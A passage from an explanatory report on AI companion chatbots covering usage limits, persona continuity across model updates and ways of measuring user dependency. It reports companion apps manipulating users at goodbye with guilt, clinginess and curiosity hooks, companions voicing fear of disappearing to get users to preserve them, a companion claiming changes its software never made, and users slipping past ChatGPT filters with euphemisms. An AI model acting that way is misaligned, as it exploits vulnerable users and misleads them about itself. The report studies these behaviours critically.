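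A daily total would catch that user, and a notice that use has doubled since last month would catch someone whose habit is growing. Either measure could still be wrong about who is being harmed. The widower's regular evening conversations could exceed a limit without doing him any harm. The student could be in trouble after a few minutes of use if he spends the rest of the evening resisting the urge to go back. A limit that users set in advance allows for these differences, although the person who most needs one may not set it or may raise it late at night.

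Designers could instead slow the conversation down. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) lists ways to discourage people from accepting an AI's answers without thinking, such as hiding a suggestion for 30 seconds while they form their own. But in a companion app, a 30-second wait before every reply might keep people there longer.

Fang and colleagues propose that a chatbot could become more emotionally distant as someone uses it more, and encourage them to spend time with other people. The encouragement seems sound, but the distance is risky. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) summarises a post by a user who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with one companion over more than a year. After an update made its replies colder and more distant, the user felt rejected and manipulated, grieved,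 and stopped using it altogether. The coldness did lead the user to leave, but a planned ending might have avoided this distress.

*Anthropomorphic technology in everyday life* reports that people may feel rejected when a humanlike product fails, for instance over a password error, and may react worse than they would if a plainer product failed. A company should therefore announce a usage limit in advance and display it outside the conversation, as a message from the app. If the companion itself says it has to leave, a lonely user may wonder what they did wrong.

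A suggestion to stop may be most persuasive when it comes from the companion. A diary-style account in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) describes an exhausted intern whose chatbot noticed her shorter replies and told her to go to bed. She agreed and was touched, because it felt like something a real friend would say. The message ended that night's conversation but may also have strengthened her bond with the chatbot, so a test of such prompts should follow people for weeks and not just record when they log off.

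A different kind of reminder tells users that they are talking to a machine. Most already know this, but some laws now require the reminder on the theory that people become attached because they forget it. In an experiment on political persuasion, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that 98 percent of people who saw no label still correctly said they had talked to an AI chatbot. Nearly 30 percent of them remembered a label that had not been there.

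Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study public health and media, argue that the reminders could backfire, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. They point out that people confide in chatbots partly because a machine won't judge them or gossip, so reminding users of this could encourage them to disclose more, which deepens attachment. The reminders could also hurt someone who feels that only the chatbot is listening.

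Laestadius and Campos-Castillo wrote an opinion paper and did not test reminders, so their paper shows that the theory behind the laws is weak, but not that the reminders do harm. They do not want to abolish the reminders. Michigan State University (2026) reports that they urge researchers to find the best wording and to measure how reminders affect emotional dependence. A company could start by randomly varying the timing, comparing a reminder at the start of a conversation with one in the middle of a confession.

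### What a companion says when the user says goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot before closing it, so the software can detect that they are about to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found that users said goodbye in 12 to 23 percent of conversations across three sets of chat records. The share rose above half in the longest conversations, where users have the most reason to take a break.

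The researchers tested how six companion apps respond to a goodbye, using 200 conversations per app. After four exchanges, they sent a message such as "I think I'll log off now" and classified the reply. Across five of the apps, 37.4 percent of replies used at least one manipulative tactic. The share ranged from 13.5 percent for Chai to 59 percent for PolyBuzz, with Replika at 31 percent and Character.AI at 26.5 percent. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being, used none.

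The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that leaving would hurt the companion, pressed for an answer, hinted at something the user would miss out on, or described physically holding the user back. A few ignored the goodbye.

GPT-4o wrote the user's side of the conversations and the goodbyes came from a prepared list, although the paper's abstract calls them "real farewells". The audit thus shows how the apps treat a new user after a few messages, not how often long-term users get such replies. On several apps, the researchers picked popular characters, and some of the possessive lines may have been part of the character's role, though that would not make them easier to resist. Flourish gave no such replies, which shows that a companion app can do without them.

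The researchers then tested whether the tactics work. They had 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie answered with a polite farewell or one of five manipulative replies, and people could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

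| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time (seconds) | Average extra messages | Intention to quit the app (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint that there is one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complaint that the user gave no answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Plea that the companion needs the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

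All five tactics kept people longer. The researchers' headline figure of up to 14 times more engagement is so large because hardly anyone wrote anything after a neutral farewell. The most effective tactic kept people for less than a minute and a half longer. Some of that is ordinary politeness, since anyone told there is one more thing to say will probably ask what it is.

Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect, and anger led people to write more in response to all five tactics, often to object. Enjoyment did not keep them in the conversation. In the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, three-quarters of people repeated that they were leaving and 43 percent replied politely, some even reassuring the chatbot. This is a small, harmless-looking version of wanting without liking, although a polite reply is far from a compulsion.

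The last column of the table matters most for companies and regulators. Clingy and coercive replies made people want to quit, so a company that cares about its reputation has some reason to remove them. The hint kept people in the conversation longest and did not make them more likely to quit, so market pressure won't remove the most effective tactic. Any rule against these tactics would have to cover friendly-sounding hooks as well as threats and guilt.

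Guilt did not explain why participants stayed, but they had known Jessie for only 15 minutes. A further experiment found that the hint worked equally well after five minutes and after 15, but it did not test people who had used a companion for a year. Long-term users in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* described companions that often expressed needs, including one that constantly asked for reassurance that the user loved him. De Freitas predicts that guilt appeals will work better on attached users, because leaving means giving up comfort and abandoning someone who seems to need them. Researchers could test this without manipulating anyone further by removing such replies for half of an app's existing users and comparing how easily the two groups leave.

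A good reply to a goodbye can be as simple as "Sleep well." It acknowledges that the user is leaving and contains no questions or time-limited offers.

### When the user is in crisis

A time limit that ends most late-night conversations harmlessly could also cut off someone who is thinking about suicide, at an hour when friends are asleep. De Freitas cites a study in which 3 percent of Replika users said the app had helped prevent them from taking their own lives. The figure is based on users' own accounts and doesn't establish what would have happened without the app, but it is a strong reason not to let a timer end such a conversation.

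Reminders that a companion is not human carry a similar risk. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo warn that they could make an isolated person in distress feel more alone and, in the most extreme cases, contribute to suicidal thinking. They suggest that researchers find out when to pause reminders as well as when to send them.

Keeping the person talking is not safe either. *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* presented chatbots with a person at risk of suicide and found serious gaps, including a failure to assess the risk. Those chatbots are no longer current. *Anthropomorphic technology in everyday life* raises the concern that a chatbot can give the illusion of human help and so delay a referral to a person who could act.

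When a conversation suggests danger, the software should therefore connect the user with human help rather than enforce the time limit. It could suspend the timer, drop any romantic or fictional role, ask directly about safety, and offer a crisis line or a call to someone the user trusts. It should stay available while the user makes contact and, if it cannot send help itself, say so plainly.

If distress unlocks more time, a user who badly wants to continue may learn to express distress, and the software will sometimes fail to recognise real distress. A company could avoid both problems by keeping a plain support mode open to everyone after the limit, without requiring proof of a crisis. The student could still ask for help there at four in the morning, but he could not continue his story.

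## What keeps a chatbot's persona the same, and what changes it

An update changed Teddy despite Vera's summaries because memory is only one of several parts that produce a persona, and a company can change the others without deleting any memories.

### The parts that carry a persona

A model's weights are the billions of numbers it uses to work out what text should come next. Training on a vast body of writing sets most of them. Post-training then adjusts them so that the model follows instructions and has a recognisable manner. At the start of a conversation, the company's software adds a system prompt, which users don't normally see and which may contain the companion's name and character. The software also adds the user's instructions and stored memories to the context. Safety filters block or replace some replies.

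| Part | Who controls it | What a user may notice when it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The company that trained the model | Different humour and vocabulary, and a different grasp of hints |
| Post-training | Usually the same company | More or less warmth, flattery and disagreement |
| System prompt | The company that runs the app | A new role, or a companion that falls out of character |
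| User instructions | The user, within the company's limits | The change they asked for, or a return to the default manner if the instructions are lost |
| Stored memory | The company, though users can often edit it | Missing history, or different parts of it coming up |
| Voice and interface | The company that runs the app | The same words from what sounds or looks like someone else |
| Safety filters | The app company or its model supplier, sometimes under pressure from regulators | Sudden refusals and changes of subject |

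An app built on another company's model can lose its persona when that company retires the model. Users can't easily tell which part of the system has changed. After Replika's 2023 update, companions answered sexual messages with "let's change the subject" (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*). The company had restricted the companions, but to the user it looked as though a partner had lost interest.

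A software fault made it possible to study the system prompt separately from memory. In February 2026, a personal agent called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, answered an ordinary greeting by referring to Paul as somebody else. Fraile Navarro (2026) found in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* that the software had sent Paul's persona to the model only at the start of the session. Every later request contained the whole conversation but not the persona.

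He first suspected that the agent's scheduled status checks had crowded out the persona, but 46 tests with the persona in place produced no failures. He then recreated the fault. When the persona was missing and the agent had just run at least one status check, 37 of 40 sessions went wrong, compared with none of 20 in which the software sent the persona every time. Restoring the persona brought Paul back in all ten tests.

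The persona could also survive for a while without its prompt. It lasted in all 20 sessions where the user had just had a personal conversation with Paul. Preliminary evidence suggests that during a conversation, a model picks up its persona partly from its own earlier processing. In *Where is the Mind?* (2026), researchers edited the activations a model had stored while writing its earlier replies but left the text unchanged. Asked "who are you?" ten times, the unedited model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", while the edited one always called itself a "language model".

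Long conversations can also weaken a persona. *AI YOU Town* (2026) describes a system that tries to prevent this by recording the persona's style, values and commitments, and updating the record every ten turns.

Users may not notice that a persona has gone, so a company that waits for complaints could miss the problem. In 18 of Fraile Navarro's sessions, the agent seemed to recover after the user contradicted it. But when he asked "who am I talking to right now?", the agent answered as Paul in only one of the 18, compared with all 17 sessions in the group that had kept the persona prompt. He devised this scoring after his coders disagreed about the original categories, which gave a similar result of 0 out of 18 against 15 out of 17. The experiments covered one persona on one model, so the rates may not apply elsewhere.

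### Moving a companion to a new model

Suppose the widower calls his companion Rosa, and the company replaces the model behind it. His memory file records that Anna died in January, he is back at choir and his granddaughter can't eat nuts. His instructions are to be gentle, use dry humour and not bring up Anna's clothes. The company copies both files to the new model word for word.

That evening he writes that choir was dreadful. The old Rosa would have joked about the tenors and asked what they sang. The new one says that must have been hard, reminds him that going back to choir took courage, and offers three tips for enjoying rehearsals. The reply is gentle and uses the right memory, but he feels he is talking to a stranger.

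| What survives | What changes | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| The name Rosa | What "gentle" and "dry humour" mean in practice | Habits that nobody wrote down, such as teasing him about the tenors |
| The facts about Anna, choir and the allergy | Which facts it thinks worth mentioning | The old model's activations from earlier conversations |
| The written rule about Anna's clothes | How reliably it follows the rule | |
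| Old transcripts, if the company copies them | The length and rhythm of replies, and what it refuses to discuss | |

According to *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026), changing an agent's model leaves most of its stored information about itself in place but can alter how the agent uses it. Rosa's jokes came from both the instruction "dry humour" and the way of joking that the old model had learned in training. The new model learned a different way, so the same instruction produces different jokes.

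He might call the new Rosa a stranger even though all its memories are intact. Earlier research that De Freitas and colleagues draw on helps explain why. When people judge whether someone is still the same person, they give more weight to moral character and personality than to memory. Relatives of people with degenerative brain disease show the same pattern. The intact memories might even make the new Rosa more unsettling, since it would still have intimate details about him but would not respond as his confidante did.

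Transcripts would help more than a memory file, because the new model could imitate the old replies. It might still respond differently to a situation that the transcripts don't cover. There is also no agreed way to check how well a transfer has worked. *Mutual Wanting in Human–AI Interaction* (2025) notes that researchers have paid little attention to keeping a persona consistent across updates, and *Towards Human-Like Interaction* (2026) leaves the criteria for continuity to future work. A simple test would be to show the widower pairs of replies to his old messages, one from each model, and see whether he could tell which were Rosa's.

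### How users judge whether it is the same companion

De Freitas and colleagues tested what makes an update feel like a loss by asking companion app users to imagine one. In the first of two main experiments, 320 users read either that their companion was unchanged or that it had turned cold, lost interest in deep conversation and rejected their attempts to spend time together. Half of each group also read that they could go back to the original. Everyone then rated, out of 100, how much they would mourn the original companion and how much it had lost its identity.

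Without the option to go back, mourning averaged 51 for the cold companion and 8 for the unchanged one. The option reduced mourning for the cold companion to 39 but raised it for the unchanged companion to 16, perhaps because the offer made people suspect a hidden change. Even with the option, users rated the cold companion's loss of identity at 70, against 23 for the unchanged one.

In the second experiment, 302 users were asked to imagine improvements to their companion. Some read that it now understood language and emotional context much better. Others read that it could now talk to thousands more people at once and was deeply in love with over 600 of them.

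| Imagined update | Loss of identity (out of 100) | Mourning (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 18 | 14 |
| Better understanding | 46 | 21 |
| Able to love hundreds of other users | 57 | 40 |

Users can notice that a companion has changed without feeling bereaved. When the companion became better at understanding, it seemed considerably less like itself, but users mourned little. They mind more when a change affects their place in the relationship, even if the companion treats them no worse. Consistent with this, users in a supplementary experiment thought that coldness or the removal of erotic roleplay disrupted a companion's identity more than the removal of its facial expressions.

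People only imagined these updates, and they read descriptions of exactly what had changed. The cold companion also rejected the user, so the experiment can't show how people would react to one that was merely less affectionate. The explanation of why the way back helped is tentative too. The researchers had predicted that it would soften mourning after users noticed a loss of identity. They concluded only after seeing the data that it instead made the loss itself seem smaller.

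### How ChatGPT users hold a persona steady

Some users try to preserve a companion themselves rather than rely on the company. Lee, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT*, interviewed 13 people with AI companions, surveyed 43 and analysed 41,867 posts and comments from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit community whose members mostly use ChatGPT. None of the interviewees had been looking for a romantic partner. About a third of the Reddit discussion concerned model changes or ways of coping with them.

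Users try to keep a persona the same through the parts of it they can control. Many write custom instructions describing the companion's traits, although some prefer to let a character emerge and have the companion write the instructions itself. Users also keep memory documents outside the app, with milestones, past discussions and descriptions of the companion. They have to prune these regularly because the chatbot can hold only so much. One woman saved a statement in which her companion described what he was, "in case I need to remind him".

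When an update changes the companion, users repeat "anchor" phrases, such as old jokes or endearments, to bring back its former manner. This may work for the same reason that a personal conversation kept Paul in character, because both the phrases and the conversation fill the context with text typical of the persona. But Lee and colleagues did not test this, and a familiar reply doesn't show that the rest of the character has returned. To get around safety filters, one user said "glow" instead of "love", while others told ChatGPT that they knew the relationship was a simulation.

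The most drastic method is to copy the instructions and memory documents to another company's chatbot. Interviewees moved their companions to Claude, Grok, Gemini and Le Chat, and one moved theirs to a model on their own computer. Their reports are more encouraging than the widower's case. One said that her companion on Grok "still says all the same things", though "maybe a little less poetic". Another accepted that his would be a little different. They may have judged the results generously because they had put so much work into the move.

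Most of these users think of the companion as separate from the platform, so moving it makes sense to them. When ChatGPT refuses something, they tend to think the company is silencing their partner, not that the partner has changed. That belief can preserve the bond through an update that might otherwise have ended it. Some preferred the companion after the change to GPT-5, including one user who described him as "no longer mindlessly sycophantic".

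Messages from several companions sometimes encouraged this work by including requests for memory documents or expressions of fear about disappearing. Lee and colleagues report that such expressions of vulnerability often strengthened the bond. Users who believe their partner will vanish unless they keep its records up to date have taken on a duty that is hard to give up.

Lee and colleagues found that disruptions rarely ended users' relationships with their companion chatbots. But they recruited from active companion communities, where people who had given up after an update would be scarce. The study is therefore better evidence of how committed users respond than of how common those responses are.

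### Whether "I missed you" has anything behind it

Companions also make claims about themselves, which users have little way to check. In *Where the Evidence Lives* (September 2026), Ikeda and Ishikawa audited Lita, a companion they had built and given to nine colleagues for about a month. They compared what Lita said about itself with its users' opinions and the system's records, then judged whether the records supported a claim, contradicted it or left it unresolved.

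Lita had three long-term stores, one for facts about each user, one for observations about their habits, and one for first-person notes on how Lita itself was changing. In the last two, the software was supposed to combine similar entries and raise the confidence assigned to those that recurred.

The store of facts worked and kept all 253. The other two stores never combined any entries. To compare two entries, the software split each into words at the spaces and looked for at least three words in common. Lita's entries were in Japanese, which doesn't put spaces between words, so each entry counted as a single word and no two entries could share three.

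Lita still talked fluently, but it kept only 106 of its 402 observations about users' habits, because each store had a size limit and the software treated every entry as equally unimportant. It kept 12 of 61 observations about the person who talked to it most, and 10 of 15 about the person who talked to it least. Lita could therefore remember a smaller share of what it had observed about someone who confided more.

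Users were right to doubt some claims about Lita. Only one of the nine agreed that it felt itself changing through its conversations, and the mechanism behind that claim had never run. But they gave its understanding of their interests a middling rating, even though most of the relevant observations had been lost. They could see what Lita remembered at a given moment, but not what it had discarded.

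Fixing the fault might not have given the claim of personal change much more support. When Ikeda and Ishikawa replayed the self-notes and had an AI judge compare them, about a quarter merged, but only two reached the confidence level the designers had set for a settled trait. The estimate is rough, because two human coders barely agreed on which notes were duplicates.

The audit did not test "I missed you", but the same method can be applied to it. The sentence suggests that the companion registered the user's absence, that the absence changed something in it, and that the change felt bad. A time stamp can support the first claim. The second requires a stored state that changes while the user is away and then affects what the companion does. A chatbot that runs only when a message arrives has no such state. Lita's software did run between conversations, drafting possible messages and sending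 very few of them, but drafting a message is not the same as being affected by someone's absence. Logs can't show whether any change felt bad.

An audit of one small research system shows that fluent speech and satisfied users don't prove that the underlying mechanisms work, but it can't show how often commercial companions make unfounded claims. Ikeda and Ishikawa recommend that companies report how much their systems store, combine and discard, and that they let users infer a change in the relationship from the companion's behaviour instead of having the companion announce it.

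### Choosing how stable to make a persona

A steady persona spares users the shock of finding their companion changed, but it may also deepen their attachment. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that consistency lets users predict how a companion will react, and therefore trust it. They also found that a perceived loss of the companion's identity led to more mourning among users who had invested more in the app, as measured by their subscriptions. Keeping a persona stable for ten years could therefore make losing it harder for users.

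It makes more sense to keep a chatbot's persona predictable, and reduce harmful dependency in other ways, than to make the persona unstable on purpose. The users in Lee and colleagues' study responded to disruption by working harder to keep their companions.

Version pinning lets users keep an older version of a model after the company releases a new one. De Freitas and colleagues recommend a similar feature, a version history that users can return to, and their first experiment suggests that it would reduce the sense of loss but not eliminate it. Replika offered existing users a return to the earlier version in March 2023. The protests over GPT-4o also suggest that having a choice matters in itself. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events" involving real mourning* describes a study of 1,482 posts from the #Keep4o movement, about 27 percent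 of which showed emotional attachment. The study concluded that the main cause of the protest was the forced switch, not attachment alone.

Even if a company keeps a model's weights fixed, the persona can change when the company changes the system prompt or filters. Old models also cost money to run and may lack later safety improvements, so few companies could promise to keep them forever. An open-ended promise may also keep people waiting, since Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that users who thought a change was reversible could become trapped in repeated attempts to fix it. Keeping a model fixed for a stated period, except for urgent safety fixes, would give users time to adjust without suggesting that it will never change.

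A company might avoid a sudden rupture by letting users try the new model alongside the old one, or by reducing warmth in small steps. Poonsiriwong and colleagues recommend advance notice and gradual "sunset modes", according to *What Happens When an AI Companion “Dies”?*, a summary on OpenAI's community forum. The notice matters as much as the pace, because without it a user whose companion grew slightly cooler every week might spend months wondering what they had done wrong. De Freitas and colleagues' scenarios all described updates that took effect at once, so they can't show whether a slower change would hurt less.

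Adjustable warmth would give users some control, and it is technically feasible because Kirk and colleagues' steering vector can be turned up or down. A user who wanted to cut back could first lower the chatbot's affection while keeping its name and memories. However, liking and separation distress peaked at about the same setting in their trial, so the level of warmth people enjoy most may also make them most attached. The researchers assigned the settings, so the trial doesn't show which ones users would choose. A modest default with an upper limit seems safer than an unrestricted range, and the company should never change the setting without telling the user.

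The case for a persona that claims no needs is stronger. Removing claims of loneliness or fear would relieve users of a duty to something that may have no needs, and would avoid statements the company can't support. Rosa could still remember choir and tease the widower about the tenors. If he had been away for four days, it could say they last spoke on Sunday, which the system's records can confirm, instead of saying it had missed him. It could also still disagree and banter, which some of Lee and colleagues' participants said made their companions feel more authentic.

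Some users would find this version less moving, and those who already have an affectionate companion might take the change as rejection. It is therefore easier to design a new persona this way than to change an existing one.

A companion could also be designed from the start to end. Poonsiriwong and colleagues designed one as a cloud with few human features and a built-in life cycle. It helps the user practise social skills in clearly fictional roleplay, and by the time it ends, the user is meant to be able to use those skills with other people. A planned ending avoids the uncertainty of a companion that is still on the phone but no longer seems itself. The design is a prototype meant to prompt discussion and has not been tested as a treatment.

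An ending can still be painful when people know its date in advance. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial knew it would last four weeks, yet most of the rise in their separation distress came in the final week. A fixed lifespan probably suits someone who wants to rehearse conversations before starting a new job better than it suits the widower, who would get to know a companion he was certain to lose.

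## Measuring dependency in users and in models

A company that changes a companion's warmth, memory or lifespan needs to know whether the change makes users more dependent. It already knows how long people talk, how often they come back and how satisfied they say they are. All three can be high both for a companion that helps people and for one they can't stop using.

Daily hours, days of use and star ratings don't measure whether a user could stop, or how the habit helps or harms him. Suppose a widower and a student both talk to an AI companion for two hours a day, open it every day for six months and rate it four stars out of five. The company's records would be the same for both, even if the widower has gone back to choir while the student has stopped answering his friends and has failed several times to cut down.

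Each metric can also mislead on its own. Time spent rises when a companion drops hints as the user says goodbye, daily use is also common with harmless word games, and satisfaction measures liking but not wanting. First impressions are especially unreliable. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people's initial preference for warm models shrank by more than half within a month.

*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) surveyed 114 American adults and found a correlation of .44 between problematic use and how often people used chatbots. Frequency therefore accounted for about a fifth of the variation in problematic use. Frequent use is a reason for a company to look more closely at someone's habits, but it does not establish that they are dependent.

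### Questionnaires about dependence and attachment

Some questionnaires draw on addiction research, with questions about preoccupation, loss of control, distress without the chatbot, and damage to work or sleep. One example is the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, which Yu, Chen and Yang published in 2024.

The Experiences in Human-AI Relationships Scale (EHARS), by Yang and Oshio (2025), applies the two dimensions of adult attachment, anxiety and avoidance, to people's relationships with AI. Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding*, argue that scales borrowed from human relationships may miss what is specific to chatbots. They interviewed 52 people who used chatbots for emotional reasons, wrote statements based on the interviews and tested them on 673 Chinese users. The resulting 20-item scale covers separation anxiety, emotional investment,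 romantic intimacy and the feeling that the AI's care is real.

Users can agree with many such statements for innocent reasons. The items below come from Suh and colleagues' survey, *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (2026) and *Beyond Overlap*, a study that used EHARS.

| Scale | Example item | An innocent reason to agree |
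|---|---|---|
| AI Dependence Scale | "I feel uneasy, anxious, or upset when I cannot use AI chatbots" | The user needs it for work and has a deadline |
| Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, adapted | "I become fully absorbed when using AI conversational agents" | The task is interesting |
| Large Language Models Dependency Scale | "It helps me feel less alone when I need to talk to someone" | It really does help |
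| EHARS | "I often ask AI to show more feeling and affection" | The user prefers a livelier character |

Questionnaires are cheap, and they can ask about things only the user knows, such as whether he has tried to stop. But researchers have mostly validated them by checking that people answer the items consistently. A common measure is Cronbach's alpha, which runs from 0 to 1 for most scales, where higher is more consistent. *Beyond Overlap* reports a good alpha of 0.82 for its seven EHARS items. Consistent answers do not show that a high scorer's use is harmful, and EHARS was designed to describe how people relate to AI, not whether the relationship hurts them. Chen and colleagues likewise present their scale as neutral about whether a bond is good or bad.

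People with higher dependency scores were more depressed and distressed in Yu's validation study, and lonelier in Suh and colleagues' survey. Either result could arise because unhappy people turn to chatbots.

Different versions of a scale also make results hard to compare. Suh and colleagues dropped two of the original items because similar questions appeared elsewhere in their survey. One covered anxiety and irritability without access, and the other covered failed attempts to cut down. Both are among the items closest to harmful dependency. The researchers also changed the response scale and the scoring, so no published cut-off applies to their results.

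*Always Want to Use it for Everything* found that 74 of 290 young adults agreed that they were dependent on chatbots, yet on average those 74 disagreed with the statements on the dependence scales. Only five of them used chatbots for companionship. Most described handing over schoolwork, decisions or writing. Some of this is ordinary reliance, such as using a chatbot to save time on research. But one person felt unable to make a decision, or to calm down when anxious, without talking to a chatbot first. The scales may be missing a real form of dependence, although people also use the word "dependent" more loosely than researchers do.

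A company could reduce this ambiguity by also asking about specific events in the past month. It could ask how many times the user tried to cut down and what happened, whether they lost sleep or canceled plans to keep talking, and whether the chatbot has helped with anything that lasted. The answers correspond more directly to the definition of harmful dependency than a total score does.

### What an average hides

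Even a good questionnaire can mislead if researchers report only the average. Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) followed 149 people for five weeks in *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*. Most of the researchers worked at Microsoft, whose Copilot was one of the four chatbots in the study. They asked 89 participants to talk to an assigned chatbot about social and emotional matters for at least ten minutes a day, while the other 60 carried on as usual.

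The survey covered five symptoms of dependence: over-reliance, excessive use, harm to other parts of life, withdrawal and loss of control. Twenty-two people, or 14.8 percent, reported at least one symptom. The average answer at the end was 1.28 on a four-point scale, which by itself would suggest that hardly anyone had a problem.

If a company published only an average of 1.28 across five answers, readers couldn't tell how many people had symptoms. An average of 1.28 means the five answers add up to 6.4, which is 1.4 points above the minimum of 5. Suppose a 3 or 4, meaning agreement, counts as a symptom. If everyone answered 2 to one or two of the statements and 1 to the rest, the average could be 1.28 with no symptoms at all. The average would also be 1.28 if 70 percent of people answered 3 to one statement and all other answers were 1.

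The share of participants with a symptom was almost the same among people assigned a chatbot (13 of 89) and those who carried on as usual (9 of 60), so the 14.8 percent figure does not mean that chatbots made one person in seven dependent. The researchers also deliberately recruited many lonely people and people with mental health conditions, so the share may be lower in the general population. One symptom does not amount to harmful dependency, but it is a reason for a company to ask the person further questions.

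Average scores also missed some participants' attachment. On average, participants slightly disagreed that they felt attached to the AI, but 36 of the 89 people assigned a chatbot agreed by the end. One of them cried when saying goodbye to ChatGPT.

Suh and colleagues followed up with the same participants a year later. The average score for problematic use was again low, at 1.62 out of 5, but seven of the 114 people scored above the midpoint. The true number may have been higher, because the 35 people who did not return were more impulsive, and 74 percent of them had reported a mental health condition, compared with 47 percent of those who did return. Long studies can lose the people who are most important to measure, so researchers should report how those who left differed from those who stayed.

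### Goodbyes, and liking against wanting

Behaviour can reveal attachment that people do not report on a questionnaire, or cast doubt on what they do report. At the end of their trial of warmer and colder models, Kirk and colleagues told participants that the AI's servers would be shutting down. Participants could finish immediately or talk to the AI once more to say goodbye. Their pay was fixed, so they earned nothing for the extra time a goodbye took.

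Overall, 44 percent chose to say goodbye. They averaged 65.6 out of 100 on separation distress, versus 35.9 for those who left at once, so the test seems to measure something related to attachment.

People also say goodbye for reasons other than attachment. Many are polite to machines, and some participants may have been curious about how the AI would respond. Participants with the coldest model said goodbye surprisingly often, and 15.8 percent of those who did felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2.0 to 3.5 percent for the other models. The test also cannot distinguish attachment from harmful dependency. The widower would probably want to say goodbye to his companion, while the student might close the app and open a rival one.

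The gap between wanting an AI and liking it is a closer measure of dependency than satisfaction is. Kirk and colleagues found that 23 percent of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. They could identify these people because they compared each participant's answers with that person's earlier ones. A satisfaction survey would show only that these people had become less satisfied.

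The measure of wanting was limited to four weekly answers to one statement, and participants gave the last answer just as they were about to lose the AI. Some people's wanting may therefore have appeared to grow mainly because the trial was ending. It would be better to ask participants at random moments whether they felt an urge to open the app, and to stop asking well before any announced ending.

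### From an odds ratio to a number needed to harm

Kirk and colleagues found that people with relationship-seeking models were more likely to show this pattern than people with relationship-avoiding ones, with an odds ratio of 1.28. This means their odds of showing it were 28 percent higher, which is not the same as being 28 percent more likely to show it. Odds are the number of people who have an outcome divided by the number who don't, so if 21 people in 100 have it, the odds are 21 to 79.

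The number needed to harm is easier to understand. It is how many people must receive one treatment rather than another for one additional person to have the bad outcome:

*number needed to harm = 1 / (share affected with treatment − share affected without it)*

To calculate it from an odds ratio, one also needs the baseline, which here is the share affected among people with relationship-avoiding models. Kirk and colleagues do not print that share, but it must be about 21 percent to fit the other figures they report. The calculation then has four steps:

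1. Convert the baseline to odds: 0.21 / 0.79 = 0.266.
2. Multiply by the odds ratio: 0.266 × 1.28 = 0.340.
3. Convert back to a share: 0.340 / 1.340 = 0.254, or 25.4 percent.
4. Divide 1 by the difference: 1 / (0.254 − 0.210) = about 23.

About one more person shows the pattern for every 23 who talk to a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one. When Kirk and colleagues compared relationship-seeking models on emotional topics with relationship-avoiding models on policy topics, the difference was about one more person for every 11.

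The number needed to harm depends heavily on the baseline. If only 2 percent of people were affected to begin with, the same odds ratio of 1.28 would give a number needed to harm of about 183. Companies should therefore publish the shares of people affected, not just the ratio.

The figure of 23 is also uncertain. Kirk and colleagues reported a one-sided p value of 0.025, which implies a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly no effect to an odds ratio of about 1.6. That range corresponds to anywhere from no extra cases to one for every 11 people. The "harm" counted here is an early warning sign of dependency, not dependency itself.

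Odds ratios can make results sound larger than they are. Kirk and colleagues write that people were twice as likely to say goodbye after a month of conversations as after a single session, based on an odds ratio of 2.02. If 44 percent said goodbye after a month, that ratio implies that about 28 percent did after one session, so people were about 1.6 times as likely to say goodbye after a month.

### Usage logs and classifiers

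A company's logs cover everyone who uses the product, including people who would never answer a survey. Companies search these logs with classifiers, software that sorts messages or conversations into categories. A classifier might pick out, for example, a message in which a student writes that he has skipped his friend's party to stay and talk with the AI.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that about 0.15 percent of weekly ChatGPT users (1,500 per million) and 0.03 percent of messages showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI called this emotional reliance and defined it as signs of an exclusive attachment that came at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations.

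The share found by the classifier is about a hundredth of the share who reported a symptom in Chandra and colleagues' study, but the two figures measure different things. Participants in that study answered direct questions about five symptoms, whereas a classifier can only detect what users type, and someone losing sleep over a companion may never mention it.

Dependency is also hard to detect when it is rare, because even a classifier with a low error rate can be wrong about most of the people it flags. If 150 people in 100,000 are dependent, a classifier that finds 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else will flag 135 people correctly and about 1,000 wrongly, so only about one flag in eight is right. A company could still use this classifier to compare two versions of a product, provided that its error rate is the same for both, but the company should not restrict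 someone's account because of a single flag.

Logs may be more useful for seeing what people use a chatbot for. In Suh and colleagues' survey, problematic use correlated more strongly with using AI to manage feelings or overcome difficulties (.69) than with how often people used it (.44). The researchers suggest that companies watch for a shift towards emotional use, which software can infer from conversations.

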